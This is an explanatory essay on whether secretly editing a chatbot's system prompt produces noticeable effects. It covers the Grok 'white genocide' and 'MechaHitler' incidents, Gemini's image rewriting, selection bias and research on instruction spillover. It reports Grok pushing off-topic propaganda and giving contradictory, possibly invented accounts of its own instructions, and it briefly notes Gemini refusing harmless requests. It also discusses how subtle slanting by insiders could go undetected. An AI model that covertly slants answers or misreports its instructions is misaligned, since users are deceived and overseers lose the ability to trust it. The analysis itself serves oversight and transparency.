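# Is manipulating a language model through its system prompt always crude and easy to notice?

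## What is a system prompt, and what would make a manipulation of it noticeable?

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a chatbot's operator writes and the language model receives before the user's message. Users normally do not see it. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok all work this way, as do many smaller assistants that other companies build on the same models. The prompt sets a tone, describes the tools the model can use, rules out certain content and supplies facts that the model could not have learned in training.

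Because the system prompt steers the model out of the user's sight, someone could also use it to push an opinion or a product. In the best-known attempt, an unauthorized edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball, and users noticed the same day. People have drawn opposite lessons from that failure, and judging between them requires knowing how the instructions reach the model and who can change them.

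### How the instructions reach the model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and continues it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that chats work the same way. The chat software keeps a list of messages, each with the role of system, user or assistant. Before each reply, it joins the messages into a single sequence, with markers showing where one stops and the next begins. The system message usually comes first, followed by the earlier exchanges and then the user's newest message. Many formats add a final marker for the start of the assistant's reply, and the model continues from there.

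In the guide's worked example, the system message is an instruction to always respond in the style of a pirate. When the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the model answers, in pirate speech, that helicopters are not food. The question has nothing to do with pirates, but the instruction applies to every response and is part of the text that the model is continuing.

The model receives the system prompt again at every turn. It does not remember the conversation, so the software joins all the messages into one prompt and feeds that in, according to Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens*. If a conversation outgrows the space available, the software has to drop part of it. The chat system in *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) drops the oldest exchanges but never the system prompt, so its instructions still apply however long the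 conversation gets.

An instruction in the system prompt doesn't always affect the answer. A rule against reproducing song lyrics, for example, should not change the answer to a question about tax. But a general prompt can have effects that its readers would not have guessed. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how often Claude models gave biased answers in an experiment called the Donation Bet, first with no system prompt and then with the one that Anthropic publishes for its claude.ai product. The product prompt cut the share of biased answers by more than half for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Asking Opus 4.7 in the user's message not to give a biased answer had little effect. The product prompt improved the results here, even though Anthropic wrote it for a consumer chatbot and not for this experiment.

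Changing a model by training takes time and money, because it means adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Changing its system prompt only requires editing a text file. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) stress in *Who Controls the Conversation?* how quickly such edits can happen, citing a single week of July 2025 in which xAI added and removed instructions for Grok on political neutrality, permitted content and viewpoint. OpenAI also edited a system prompt in April 2025, after its GPT-4o model had begun to flatter users excessively. An OpenAI employee quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) said that the company had rolled out its first fix, a new system message, the night before.

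### Who writes it, and who could tamper with it

Several parties can write instructions for the same assistant, and some outrank others. The model's developer ranks highest. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an account of the company's rules for its models, gives every instruction an authority level, and neither business customers nor users can override the highest ones. The team that runs a particular product ranks next. Anthropic's product prompts govern its own chat apps, and updates to them do not apply to the programming interface through which other companies use Claude. A business customer that builds an assistant on that interface writes its own system prompt, with its own tone and subject matter. The user's message ranks below all of these, so if a system prompt forbids copyrighted material and a user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, the model should refuse.

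The arrangement is less reliable than the ranking suggests. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier research finding that models often struggle to follow complex constraints, particularly in long dialogues. It also points out that the parties add their instructions without seeing one another's, so in some supply chains nobody is in a good position to know all the instructions.

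At each layer, there are insiders whose jobs give them access to change a deployed system prompt. They might work for the model developer, a product team or the travel company that rents the model. The number of people an edit affects depends on the layer. Someone at the travel company can slant one assistant, while someone on the product team behind a popular chatbot can slant it for everyone who uses it. The safeguards against such edits are mostly procedural. xAI had a code review for prompt changes in May 2025, but the company said the Grok edit had circumvented it, as TechCentral's *Grok's South Africa blunder raises alarms over chatbot oversight* (2025) reported.

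A single sentence added to a system prompt would be one among many. The Greek news site in.gr, in *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, reported that the prompts of popular chatbots run from 2,300 to 27,000 words, citing a May 2026 Washington Post article by Kevin Schaul. The texts came from Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist in Iceland who had persuaded the chatbots to reveal them. AI World's *System prompts and what they tell us about the chat* (2026) puts the prompt of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at around 25,000 words, or some 70 pages, and describes those of xAI and Alibaba as short. It also warns that extracting prompts has become harder and that the results should be treated with some caution. Drew Breunig's *Claude's System Prompt* (2025) counted 16,739 words for Claude and 2,218 for OpenAI's o4-mini model in ChatGPT. Assistants with one narrow job have much shorter prompts. Those of the 1,107 custom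 chatbots in the collection that Neumann and colleagues assembled for their 2026 study averaged 2,841 characters, about a page.

Much of a long prompt describes tools. Among these descriptions, companies scatter short notes, which Breunig calls hot fixes, to correct misbehaviour they discovered after release. Claude's prompt had one stating that Donald Trump was president, because the model's training data ended before the election. Another, in the prompt for OpenAI's programming tool Codex, forbids the model to mention goblins, raccoons and pigeons unless the user's query clearly calls for it.

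### Three questions in place of one

Whether a manipulation is conspicuous sounds like one question, but an edit can be conspicuous in one respect and well hidden in another. It helps to ask separately:

1. Does the instruction alter answers to unrelated questions?
2. Does a user notice the slant in answers to the relevant ones?
3. Can anyone trace the slant to the system prompt?

In a hypothetical case, an insider at a travel company edits the prompt of its trip-planning assistant so that the assistant favours one airline. If it then praises the airline when people ask what to pack for Norway or whether they need a visa for India, users hardly need to be alert to notice. This effect of an instruction on answers to questions it was not meant for is called spillover.

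Now suppose the assistant mentions the airline only when people ask about flights, but recommends it even when a rival is cheaper and quicker. Someone who tested the assistant only on packing and visa questions would find nothing wrong, but a traveller who compared fares would notice the bias.

Suppose instead that each recommendation looks reasonable to the traveller who gets it, unrelated answers haven't changed, and no customer complains. Then a colleague of the insider opens the prompt for some routine reason, reads the line about the airline, and discovers the scheme that users, who couldn't see the prompt, had missed.

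A user can also notice that an answer is slanted without being able to trace the slant to an instruction. A frequent flyer might correctly conclude that the assistant favours one airline, but not know why. The company might have a commission deal, the flight data might list more of that airline's seats, the model might have picked up a preference from its training text, or the airline might be the best on the routes this person flies. Neumann and colleagues warn that real users may mistake the effects of a system prompt for the model's own character.

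Asking a chatbot is a poor way to trace its odd behavior to the system prompt, because some operators instruct their models not to disclose the prompt, and a model that does produce one may be making it up. Outside experts can do better, but they also have to guess. In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (May 2025), two computer scientists both pointed to the system prompt, but one of them, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, also thought that a bad round of fine-tuning (further training on a small set of new examples) could have caused Grok's behavior.

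Manipulation would be much easier to trace if labs published their system prompts, but only some do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credits Anthropic and xAI with publishing theirs and finds no transparency for the frontier systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Willison (2026) calls Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its user-facing chat systems, so the two sources disagree about xAI. Even Anthropic's published text left out the descriptions of the model's tools in 2025. The amount left out may be large. The nine official Anthropic prompts in the 2026 study averaged under 12,000 characters, while the Claude prompt that Breunig counted filled 110 kilobytes, roughly nine times as much, though the comparison is rough because some of the nine were for older models.

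RC Trust's *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026) reports that in the same study's survey of 109 people, 89 percent wanted greater transparency about system prompts and 79 percent wanted some control over them. The study's lead author works at RC Trust, the research centre that published the article.

### Too blunt a tool, or only clumsy hands?

One view is that system prompts are too blunt for quiet steering. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, came close to this view when he explained to 404 Media why he suspected Grok's prompt. He said that it is not easy to make a language model spread one person's ideology quickly, and that a more careful change to the model's weights would have affected only the relevant questions but taken much longer. He thought someone had instead placed text in front of everything people sent to Grok. Riedl added that models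 can react unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially when these conflict with other instructions from the platform or the user.

A manipulation of the system prompt can become noticeable by affecting answers it was not meant to, because the prompt is part of the input for every answer, relevant or not. Any limits on when an instruction applies are also just text that the model has to interpret each time, and whoever adds a line cannot foresee how it will interact with the thousands of words already there. An insider who wants to slant answers on one subject therefore relies on the model to judge, millions of times, which questions belong to that subject.

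But Guzdial was diagnosing one incident. He inferred a hasty prompt edit from irrelevant answers, and that inference can be sound even if some prompt edits don't produce irrelevant answers. Riedl's remarks also allow for such edits. He said that if the prompt was the cause, xAI had deployed it without sufficient testing. Testers might have caught the fault and tried to fix it.

The opposing view is that only unskilled edits have been blunt. Breunig (2025), in *Explaining System Prompts & Recent Writing*, described the Grok edit as a hot fix that an xAI employee bungled, and supposed that better ones exist and are far less noticeable. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* acknowledged that the scheme was almost certain to fail because Grok's answers were irrelevant, but assumed that later interventions would become "more subtle, relevant, and personalized".

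There are two reasons to think that manipulation through a system prompt can be hard to notice. First, the public learns only of the manipulations that somebody caught, so a list of known cases will contain many clumsy ones even if most manipulations are subtle. Second, companies routinely write narrow rules into their prompts, and users can easily miss the effects. Codex's prompt, for example, has a rule against mentioning pigeons, but probably few people who use it for programming have wondered why it doesn't mention them.

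The argument is weak because it relies on unseen cases. Breunig says outright that he is assuming, and Platformer was making a forecast. A goblin rule is also easier to write than a slant, because the model only has to leave out something that hardly anyone wanted. Favouring an airline or a political party means changing the substance of answers that people asked for and may check.

All four of these people were commenting within two weeks of the incident, and none of them offered a measurement. Operators had not supplied one either, and Neumann and colleagues find that developers rarely report systematic tests of what their system prompts do. A test could narrow the disagreement about spillover. If prompts are blunt by nature, an instruction about one airline should keep affecting answers about visas and luggage however carefully its author has limited it. If the fault lay with the people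 who edited the prompt, the share of those answers affected should fall towards zero as the editing improves. The test would not show whether travellers who did ask about flights would notice anything, because it would measure the model's answers rather than people's reactions to them.

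## What happened when blunt instructions reached live chatbots?

The idea that a manipulated system prompt is easy to notice comes mostly from a few public failures. In February 2024, Google had to stop its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people. Grok failed in May 2025 and failed worse that July. Blunt instructions, which demand a topic, opinion or tone without limiting when it applies, probably contributed to all three failures, though the exact cause is uncertain for Gemini and for Grok's July failure.

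### Grok and South Africa, May 2025

On 13 May 2025, xAI's owner Elon Musk used his social network, X, to share a video of a South African road lined with white crosses. The original poster had claimed that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. Some users tagged Grok, xAI's chatbot, in replies to ask whether this was true, and it answered that the crosses represented farmers of any race. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* suggests that Musk, or employees who wanted to please him, then intervened, but says there is no proof that Musk was involved.

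According to xAI, someone edited Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. In the hours that followed, Grok brought up South Africa in replies to all sorts of posts. When a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then moved on to "white genocide" and the anti-apartheid chant "Kill the Boer", according to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025). Another user wanted an analysis of a video of a small pig and got South African material instead. A third asked who was sitting next to the actor Timothée Chalamet at a basketball game, and Grok wrongly replied that the post was about South African politics. The last two examples come from The Atlantic's *The Day Grok Told Everyone About ‘White Genocide’* (2025).

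Gizmodo's *Grok AI is replying to random tweets with information about white genocide* reports that Grok gave ordinary replies to two unrelated prompts a reporter tried the same day, a popular joke about a budget and a Time magazine article. So the spillover rate, the share of unrelated answers that an instruction visibly changes, was below 100 percent, but none of the press reports estimates it.

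The edit was also weak propaganda, because it forced the topic into the conversation without getting Grok to clearly endorse the claim of genocide. In the baseball reply that 404 Media reprinted, Grok added that official data show farm murders as part of broader crime, and that mainstream analyses find no conclusive evidence of genocide.

People noticed Grok's behaviour in less than a day. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, with documenting it first. CNBC reporters then asked Grok their own questions and got similar replies, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. By that afternoon Grok had stopped, and most of the posts had been deleted.

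### What Grok and xAI said about the cause

When users asked Grok what was going on, it told one of them that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. It gave Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and newspaper columnist, what it called the verbatim text of its instructions. Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* reproduces this text, which directs Grok to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to reflect that view "even if the query is unrelated".

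If that last phrase is genuine, whoever made the edit asked for the spillover, so the incident shows little about what happens when someone tries to avoid it. But Tufekci herself warned that Grok might have made the text up. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, also doubted the wording was real. He suspected that xAI had given the instruction to a separate model, which prepared a "Post Analysis" for Grok to read before it replied, and he pointed to several replies in which Grok had mentioned such an analysis.

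Grok's other explanations don't help establish what happened. It wrote to CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote "white genocide". In a later reply quoted by The Present Age (2025), it wrote that it had no such instruction and attributed its behavior to an over-weighted subset of its training data. These accounts contradict one another, and some drew on news reports and users' posts that Grok could read, so they are closer to summaries of the speculation than to first-hand evidence.

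xAI gave its explanation late on 15 May, after more than a day of silence. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints it in full. The company said that someone had made an unauthorized modification to the prompt of the Grok response bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever did so had circumvented the existing code review for prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It would also add checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed.

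Reporters established independently that Grok gave these replies, that the questions had nothing to do with South Africa, and that the replies stopped within hours. Much of the rest of the usual story comes from xAI, including when the edit was made, that it was made in the response bot's prompt, that it was unauthorized, and that it evaded review. The company's account fits what outside experts had already guessed, but they based their guesses on the same replies. VentureBeat notes that xAI gave no names and did not specify what had changed or how the change got through the approval process.

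The edit may also have had a less obvious effect. On 15 May, Grok expressed doubt about the accepted figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, saying that political narratives can distort numbers. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI attributed this answer to the same unauthorized change, but The Decoder wrote in a 19 May update that the company had not made the connection clear. If the edit was responsible, it was still affecting answers after the irrelevant replies had stopped. This answer was on topic in a conversation about the Holocaust, so a reader needed to know some history to see that anything was wrong.

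### "MechaHitler", July 2025

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over that weekend the company added two instructions to Grok's prompt, which was by then public. They told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. On the morning of Tuesday 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that users were already complaining about the change in the instructions and in the chatbot's views.

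By that Tuesday, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein, and posting stereotypes about Jews in response to a surname. When a user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it further, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*. Grok stopped posting text replies that afternoon, and xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims the same day.

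xAI blamed different sentences from the deleted line, though that sequence makes the deletion look like the cause and much of the reporting treats it that way. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored a set of deprecated instructions and had been live for 16 hours. By that timetable, the bad instructions were in force until about 3 p.m. on Tuesday.

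To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which means that its engineers took parts of the instructions out and looked at how the answers changed. The company's explanation, as quoted by Willison (2025), names three lines:

- Grok should be frank and not fear offending people who are politically correct.
- It should pick up the tone and context of the post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

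xAI thought that the second line had done particular damage, because it led Grok to carry on in the spirit of the earlier posts in a thread even when those were hateful. Musk's own version, posted on 9 July, was that Grok had been too compliant with its users. This is compatible with the company's account but puts more of the blame on the people who provoked the bot.

xAI added one of the two lines about political correctness deliberately and in public, a day or more before the worst posts, and the other came back by accident. There is some reason to believe the deliberate line was not enough to cause the outburst alone. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* points out that a similar permission stayed in the newer Grok 4's prompt after xAI had removed it from Grok 3's, and xAI restored a prompt containing it on 15 July. The company evidently did not think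 the line was the main problem. But the two models may react differently to the same words, and the evidence that the line was not to blame comes from xAI's own testing. The two sets of instructions could also have caused the outburst in combination.

Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, gave NPR a more general explanation. He said developers initially train these models on unfiltered internet text, which includes a great deal of hatred, and the new instructions seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce it. His view helps explain how this could happen even though none of the suspected lines mentions Hitler or Jews. In May, by xAI's account, the instruction had named the topic that users then saw. In July, instructions about Grok's manner produced content that xAI said it didn't want, and its engineers had to run experiments to find which sentences were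 responsible, even though they had the full text.

Grok 4 later sometimes answered "MechaHitler" when users asked for its surname. According to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), it had searched the web and found jokes about the July incident. Someone who saw only the answer could easily have blamed the system prompt instead.

### Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024

The Gemini case is older, and Google was not trying to push a hidden opinion. At the start of February 2024, Google added image generation to Gemini, including images of people. Users then found that it handled history badly. A request for a German soldier in 1943 could return Black and Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms, and a request for a pope could return one who was not white. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that Google paused the generation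 of images of people on 22 February.

The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google wanted people all over the world to see a range of ethnicities when they asked for, say, football players, but its "tuning" had failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range. He added that the model had separately become too cautious and was refusing harmless requests.

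Raghavan did not say what the tuning involved. Many observers thought that Gemini was quietly adding ethnicities to users' requests before passing the requests to the image model. The best evidence came from Peter Gostev, an AI expert who published a way to make Gemini reveal the instructions it used when generating images. According to Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, he saw that Google's changes explicitly mentioned different ethnicities. OpenAI was known to do something similar in ChatGPT. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* reported that the bot had edited requests for the image model DALL-E 3.

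Others were more careful. The Decoder wrote only that Google "appears" to use such a mechanism, and the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* called the images a strong hint but not certain proof. Hidden rewriting is the most likely cause, given what Gostev extracted, but Google's explanation neither confirms it nor rules it out. An adjustment to the image model's weights could have produced similar pictures.

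If the rewriting theory is right, the instruction suited most requests. Someone who asks for a picture of a person walking a dog may well be happy with a range of people. But its author had left out the exceptions, and the omission became clear when people asked for Vikings and popes.

### The three cases compared

| | Grok, May 2025 | Grok, July 2025 | Gemini, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of instruction | Give a specific response on a political topic (xAI's account) | Be frank, match the thread's tone, be engaging (xAI's account); a permission to be politically incorrect was also in the prompt | Probably: add varied ethnicities to requests for pictures of people |
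| Visible symptom | South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects | Praise of Hitler and antisemitic posts | Historically false pictures, such as non-white Nazi soldiers |
| Who found it | Users and a New York Times reporter | Users; xAI says that it also saw the posts that morning | Gostev found the instruction; users found the pictures |
| Time to discovery | Less than a day | Less than a day after the update that xAI blames | About a week for the instruction, up to three weeks for the public outcry |
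| Were outputs public? | Yes | Yes | Only when users shared them |

The Gemini fault, which appeared in private chats, took the longest to discover, as one would expect. Grok answers in public threads, so a reporter could scroll through its replies and see the same subject come up repeatedly. A person who gets one strange answer in a private chat may put it down to the usual unreliability of chatbots. If the May edit had gone into an assistant inside a banking app, people would probably have taken longer to recognise the pattern. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the Gemini fault also showed up in a narrower set of requests, such as those for pictures of popes, which most people don't make.

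Grok's misbehavior was also much easier to notice than to trace. Users saw it immediately in May, but the public still has only xAI's description of the edit. xAI did not name the sentences it held responsible for the July posts until 12 July. With Gemini the order was reversed, since Gostev exposed the apparent instruction by inspecting Gemini's instructions about two weeks before the outcry over its effects.

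These cases are an odd basis for judging covert manipulation. Only the May edit fits the description of an insider secretly changing a prompt to push a political line. The July failure was an accident, if xAI is right, and Gemini's came from a defensible policy that Google applied too widely. There is no good evidence in any of the three cases that the author tried and failed to keep the effect out of unrelated answers.

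### From the known cases to all cases

Even a longer list of genuine manipulations would probably overrepresent blunt ones, since those are easier to catch. Suppose, using invented figures, that insiders have carried out 100 blunt manipulations and 100 subtle ones, and that people find 95 percent of the blunt ones and 5 percent of the subtle ones. Then 95 of the 100 known cases would be blunt, although blunt cases make up only half of the total, and 95 of the 100 undiscovered cases would be subtle.

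In general, the ratio of blunt to subtle cases we know about equals the true ratio multiplied by how many times more likely people are to find a blunt case than a subtle one. In the example, that factor is 95 divided by 5, or 19, so a true ratio of 1 to 1 becomes 19 to 1 among known cases.

We can use the same invented discovery rates to work out how much we should learn from three known cases, all of them blunt. The last column shows the answer if people found blunt and subtle manipulation equally often.

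| True share of manipulations that are blunt | Share of known cases that are blunt | Chance that three known cases are all blunt | Same chance if both kinds were equally easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 31% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 95% | 86% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 98% | 73% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*All figures are invented or calculated from invented figures.*

If blunt and subtle manipulations were discovered at equal rates, three blunt cases out of three would be decent evidence that most manipulations are blunt. That result is about six times as likely when the true share is 90 percent as when it is 50 percent. With the lopsided rates, it is only about 1.15 times as likely, so someone who started out undecided between the two shares should stay almost undecided. The calculation also overstates the evidence because it treats the cases as independent random draws. Two of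 them come from the same company, and writers, including those who compile lists of AI failures, pick these cases because they are spectacular.

None of this shows that subtle manipulations exist, and the bottom row of the table is consistent with the record. Selection bias is a reason to distrust inferences from the known cases, but we can't use it to estimate how many unknown ones there are. In May 2025, The Atlantic raised the possibility that xAI had altered Grok in subtler and more successful ways, but it gave no example. Such arguments can become impossible to refute when people treat a lack of evidence as proof that the manipulation was skilful.

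The sceptic can also challenge the 5 percent figure, because it assumes that subtle manipulations are hard to find, which is a large part of what is in dispute. If readers were good at spotting slanted answers, or if colleagues usually found the offending line in the prompt, the discovery rate for subtle cases might be 60 or 80 percent, and the known cases would be a reasonable guide to the rest. Companies could also distort the record by finding and reversing bad edits without announcing them. It's unclear whether they would be more likely to catch crude edits or subtle ones.

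The known cases differ somewhat, however. In February 2025, X users found that someone had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, a much narrower instruction than the one in May. The New York Times later found a shift in Grok's politics that was less glaring than anything in the three failures. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters gave Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. By 11 July 2025, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on social issues such as abortion.

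One of the questions was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the 16 May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. Both replies stayed on the user's topic, so a person who saw only the second would have had no irrelevant passage to alert them. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, so the prompts are the likely cause.

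This is better evidence against the sceptic than the invented percentages, because it shows that a prompt can shift on-topic answers without putting something absurd in each one. It isn't a case of successful concealment, though, since xAI made these changes openly as the operator and users were complaining about the July instructions within days. We also can't tell from it how many people would have noticed the shift without knowing about the prompt. The Times could compare versions because it had the old prompts, which xAI had been publishing since the May incident.

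## Why do blunt instructions show up in unrelated answers?

The system prompt is part of the input for every answer, and a language model has no separate component that checks which lines apply to a question. Each token of the answer can depend on any line in the prompt, including instructions unrelated to the question.

Suppose the travel company's prompt tells its assistant to promote one airline but doesn't specify when, and a user asks what to pack for Norway. The model can only infer from context whether the company wants the airline mentioned in packing advice. A human employee would probably guess not. But developers train models to follow operators' instructions, and packing advice with an added sentence about the airline follows the instruction while still helping the user. If the model treats doubtful cases this way, the airline will turn up in all sorts of answers.

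Researchers have good evidence for parts of this explanation, namely that irrelevant text in the input affects answers and that models apply rules too widely. The role of training is closer to conjecture.

### Words and ideas that leak

A word becomes more likely to appear in an answer simply because it is in the input. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked five models simple factual questions, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside. They put either an unrelated fact, such as the capital of Canada, or a single random word, such as "Promotion", before the question. The models consistently gave the irrelevant word a higher probability of coming next, in some cases 10 to 100 times higher.

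Even after this increase, the word would usually stay out of the answer, because its starting probability was typically between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Niu and colleagues linked the effect to between 3 and 10 percent of the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When they switched these heads off, the effect largely disappeared. They used GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, all small by current standards.

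Associated ideas can leak into answers too. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) measured this "semantic leakage" with 109 pairs of prompts. In a typical pair, one prompt was neutral ("His favorite food is") and the other added an irrelevant detail, such as that he likes koalas. GPT-4o completed the koala version with eucalyptus leaves. For each pair, the researchers checked which answer was closer in meaning to the added detail. Without leakage, it should be the answer to the prompt with the detail about half the time. All 13 models exceeded 50 percent, and GPT-4o scored 70, 77 and 85 percent on three automatic measures.

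A score of 77 percent means that about 54 percent of the answers leaked, assuming the rest split evenly. If *p* is the share that leaked, the score is *p* + (1 − *p*)/2. This figure can't be used to estimate leakage in ordinary conversations, because the researchers chose details with strong associations. They also studied stray remarks, whereas a system prompt contains instructions that the model is supposed to act on.

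### Rules applied too widely

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, came closer to measuring spillover directly. They assembled 100 pieces of feedback that each suited only some requests. One, for example, asked for code without explanation in answers to specific Python questions. They put each piece in the prompt of Mistral-7B, a small open model, with an instruction to apply it only where it was relevant, and compared the answers with those the model gave without the feedback. A score of 1 meant that an answer followed the feedback much better than the one given without it, and 0 meant no difference.

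| Method | Change where the feedback applied | Change where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with step-by-step reasoning about whether it applied | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Retraining on examples of where to apply the feedback and where not to | 0.563 | 0.150 |

*Average scores from Stephan and colleagues. The right-hand column covers unrelated questions and near misses, such as a question about C++ libraries.*

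These are average amounts of change, so 0.503 doesn't mean that half of the unrelated answers changed. The right-hand column also ignores the direction of the change, so random differences between two answers raise its values. But randomness can't explain most of the 0.503, because the retrained model scored only 0.150 on the same measure.

Having the model reason before answering halved the unwanted change, but also cut the wanted change by about 40 percent. The model used the feedback less overall and became only somewhat better at applying it where it belonged. Retraining worked much better, but someone who can edit only the system prompt can't retrain the model.

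Assistants that remember their users have a similar problem. Their software stores facts from past conversations and inserts some of them into the model's input when the user asks something new. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes 318 questions unrelated to the user's stored interests. A language model graded the answers on whether they avoided needless personal references, with 100 as a perfect score. GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 without memory, 78 with the simplest memory system and 38 with the worst of the four. Gemini 2.5 Flash's corresponding scores were 99.6, 69 and 26.

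The memory software was partly responsible, because it fetched stored facts even when none was relevant. A system prompt is likewise present whatever the question is. Hu and colleagues found that the models gave the stored facts more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. But attention scores are weak evidence about causes, and stored facts aren't instructions, so the finding may not apply to system prompts.

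Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tested more directly whether models can judge relevance. They showed a model a question and one stored preference, and asked whether the preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it. For example, a taste for music with a strong rhythm is irrelevant when someone wants audio to fall asleep to. When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people chose it 86 percent of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38 percent, GPT-4.1 28 percent and GPT-5 12 percent.

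Picking at random among three options would give 33 percent, so GPT-5 was systematically inclined to use preferences it should have ignored. It did much better, at 82 percent, when the preference should have dominated. GPT-5 made these errors even though the researchers had explicitly told the models to judge whether each preference applied.

### Does training tip the doubtful cases?

These results show that models tend to use whatever is in the input, but they don't establish why. One plausible explanation is the way developers reward models. A grader can easily spot an ignored instruction and mark the answer down, but may not mind an unnecessary sentence. A model trained on many such grades would learn to follow the instruction when in doubt.

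Gonen and colleagues provide some indirect support. They compared Llama models trained only to continue text with versions tuned to follow instructions, and the tuned versions mostly leaked more. On one measure, the smaller Llama 3 model's score rose from 70 to 78 percent. The researchers suspected that tuning rewards answers that seem specific and informative, but they hadn't tested this. Because the comparison concerns stray associations, it doesn't show that training models to obey operators makes them apply instructions too widely. Testing that would require training the same model with different amounts of practice in obeying operators and comparing the spillover.

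Feng and colleagues prefer another explanation, that models reuse words and styles already in their input, much as Niu and colleagues observed. If they are right, some spillover would occur even in models that weren't trained to obey.

Models can also respect written limits. *ContextAdapt* (2026) tested them on professional rules with documented exceptions. The models wrongly invoked an exception in 1.3 percent of the relevant responses, and in 3.5 percent they followed the default rule when an exception applied. The second, more common error is consistent with models over-applying standing rules, but both error rates are far lower than the failure rates in the memory tests.

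### Missing conditions, emphasis and prohibitions

A missing condition is the easiest of these to test, because a researcher can add the condition and count the errors again. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) did this with a system that rates the severity of weather hazards. With a neutral prompt, the system raised a false alarm in 87.5 percent of 32 cases. Adding one sentence about what to do when there was no hazard cut the rate to 31.3 percent.

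But the sentence was not essential. The system's full production prompt caused no false alarms with the sentence and only one without it, so something else in the longer prompt evidently had the same effect. A missing condition may therefore do little harm if the rest of the prompt makes the limits clear, although 32 cases in one application are weak evidence for a general rule.

*External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) describes a similar fault in content moderation, where software gave the model past rulings on similar posts. In one case, someone had written about being exhausted and crying at their desk. The model correctly treated this as ordinary sadness when it had no past rulings, but classed it as a more serious mental-health risk when it was given them, because those rulings also mentioned things like loneliness. The paper attributes the error to overly broad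 triggers and missing exclusions.

Much less is known about emphasis. Capital letters, words like "always" and repetition might make a model treat an instruction as more important, and so apply it in more doubtful cases. This is conjecture, since none of these experiments varied the emphasis while keeping the instruction the same. Companies seem to think emphasis helps. Claude's rule against reproducing song lyrics has "NEVER" in capitals, according to in.gr. But capitals might make a model follow a rule more reliably where it applies without making it apply the rule in the wrong places.

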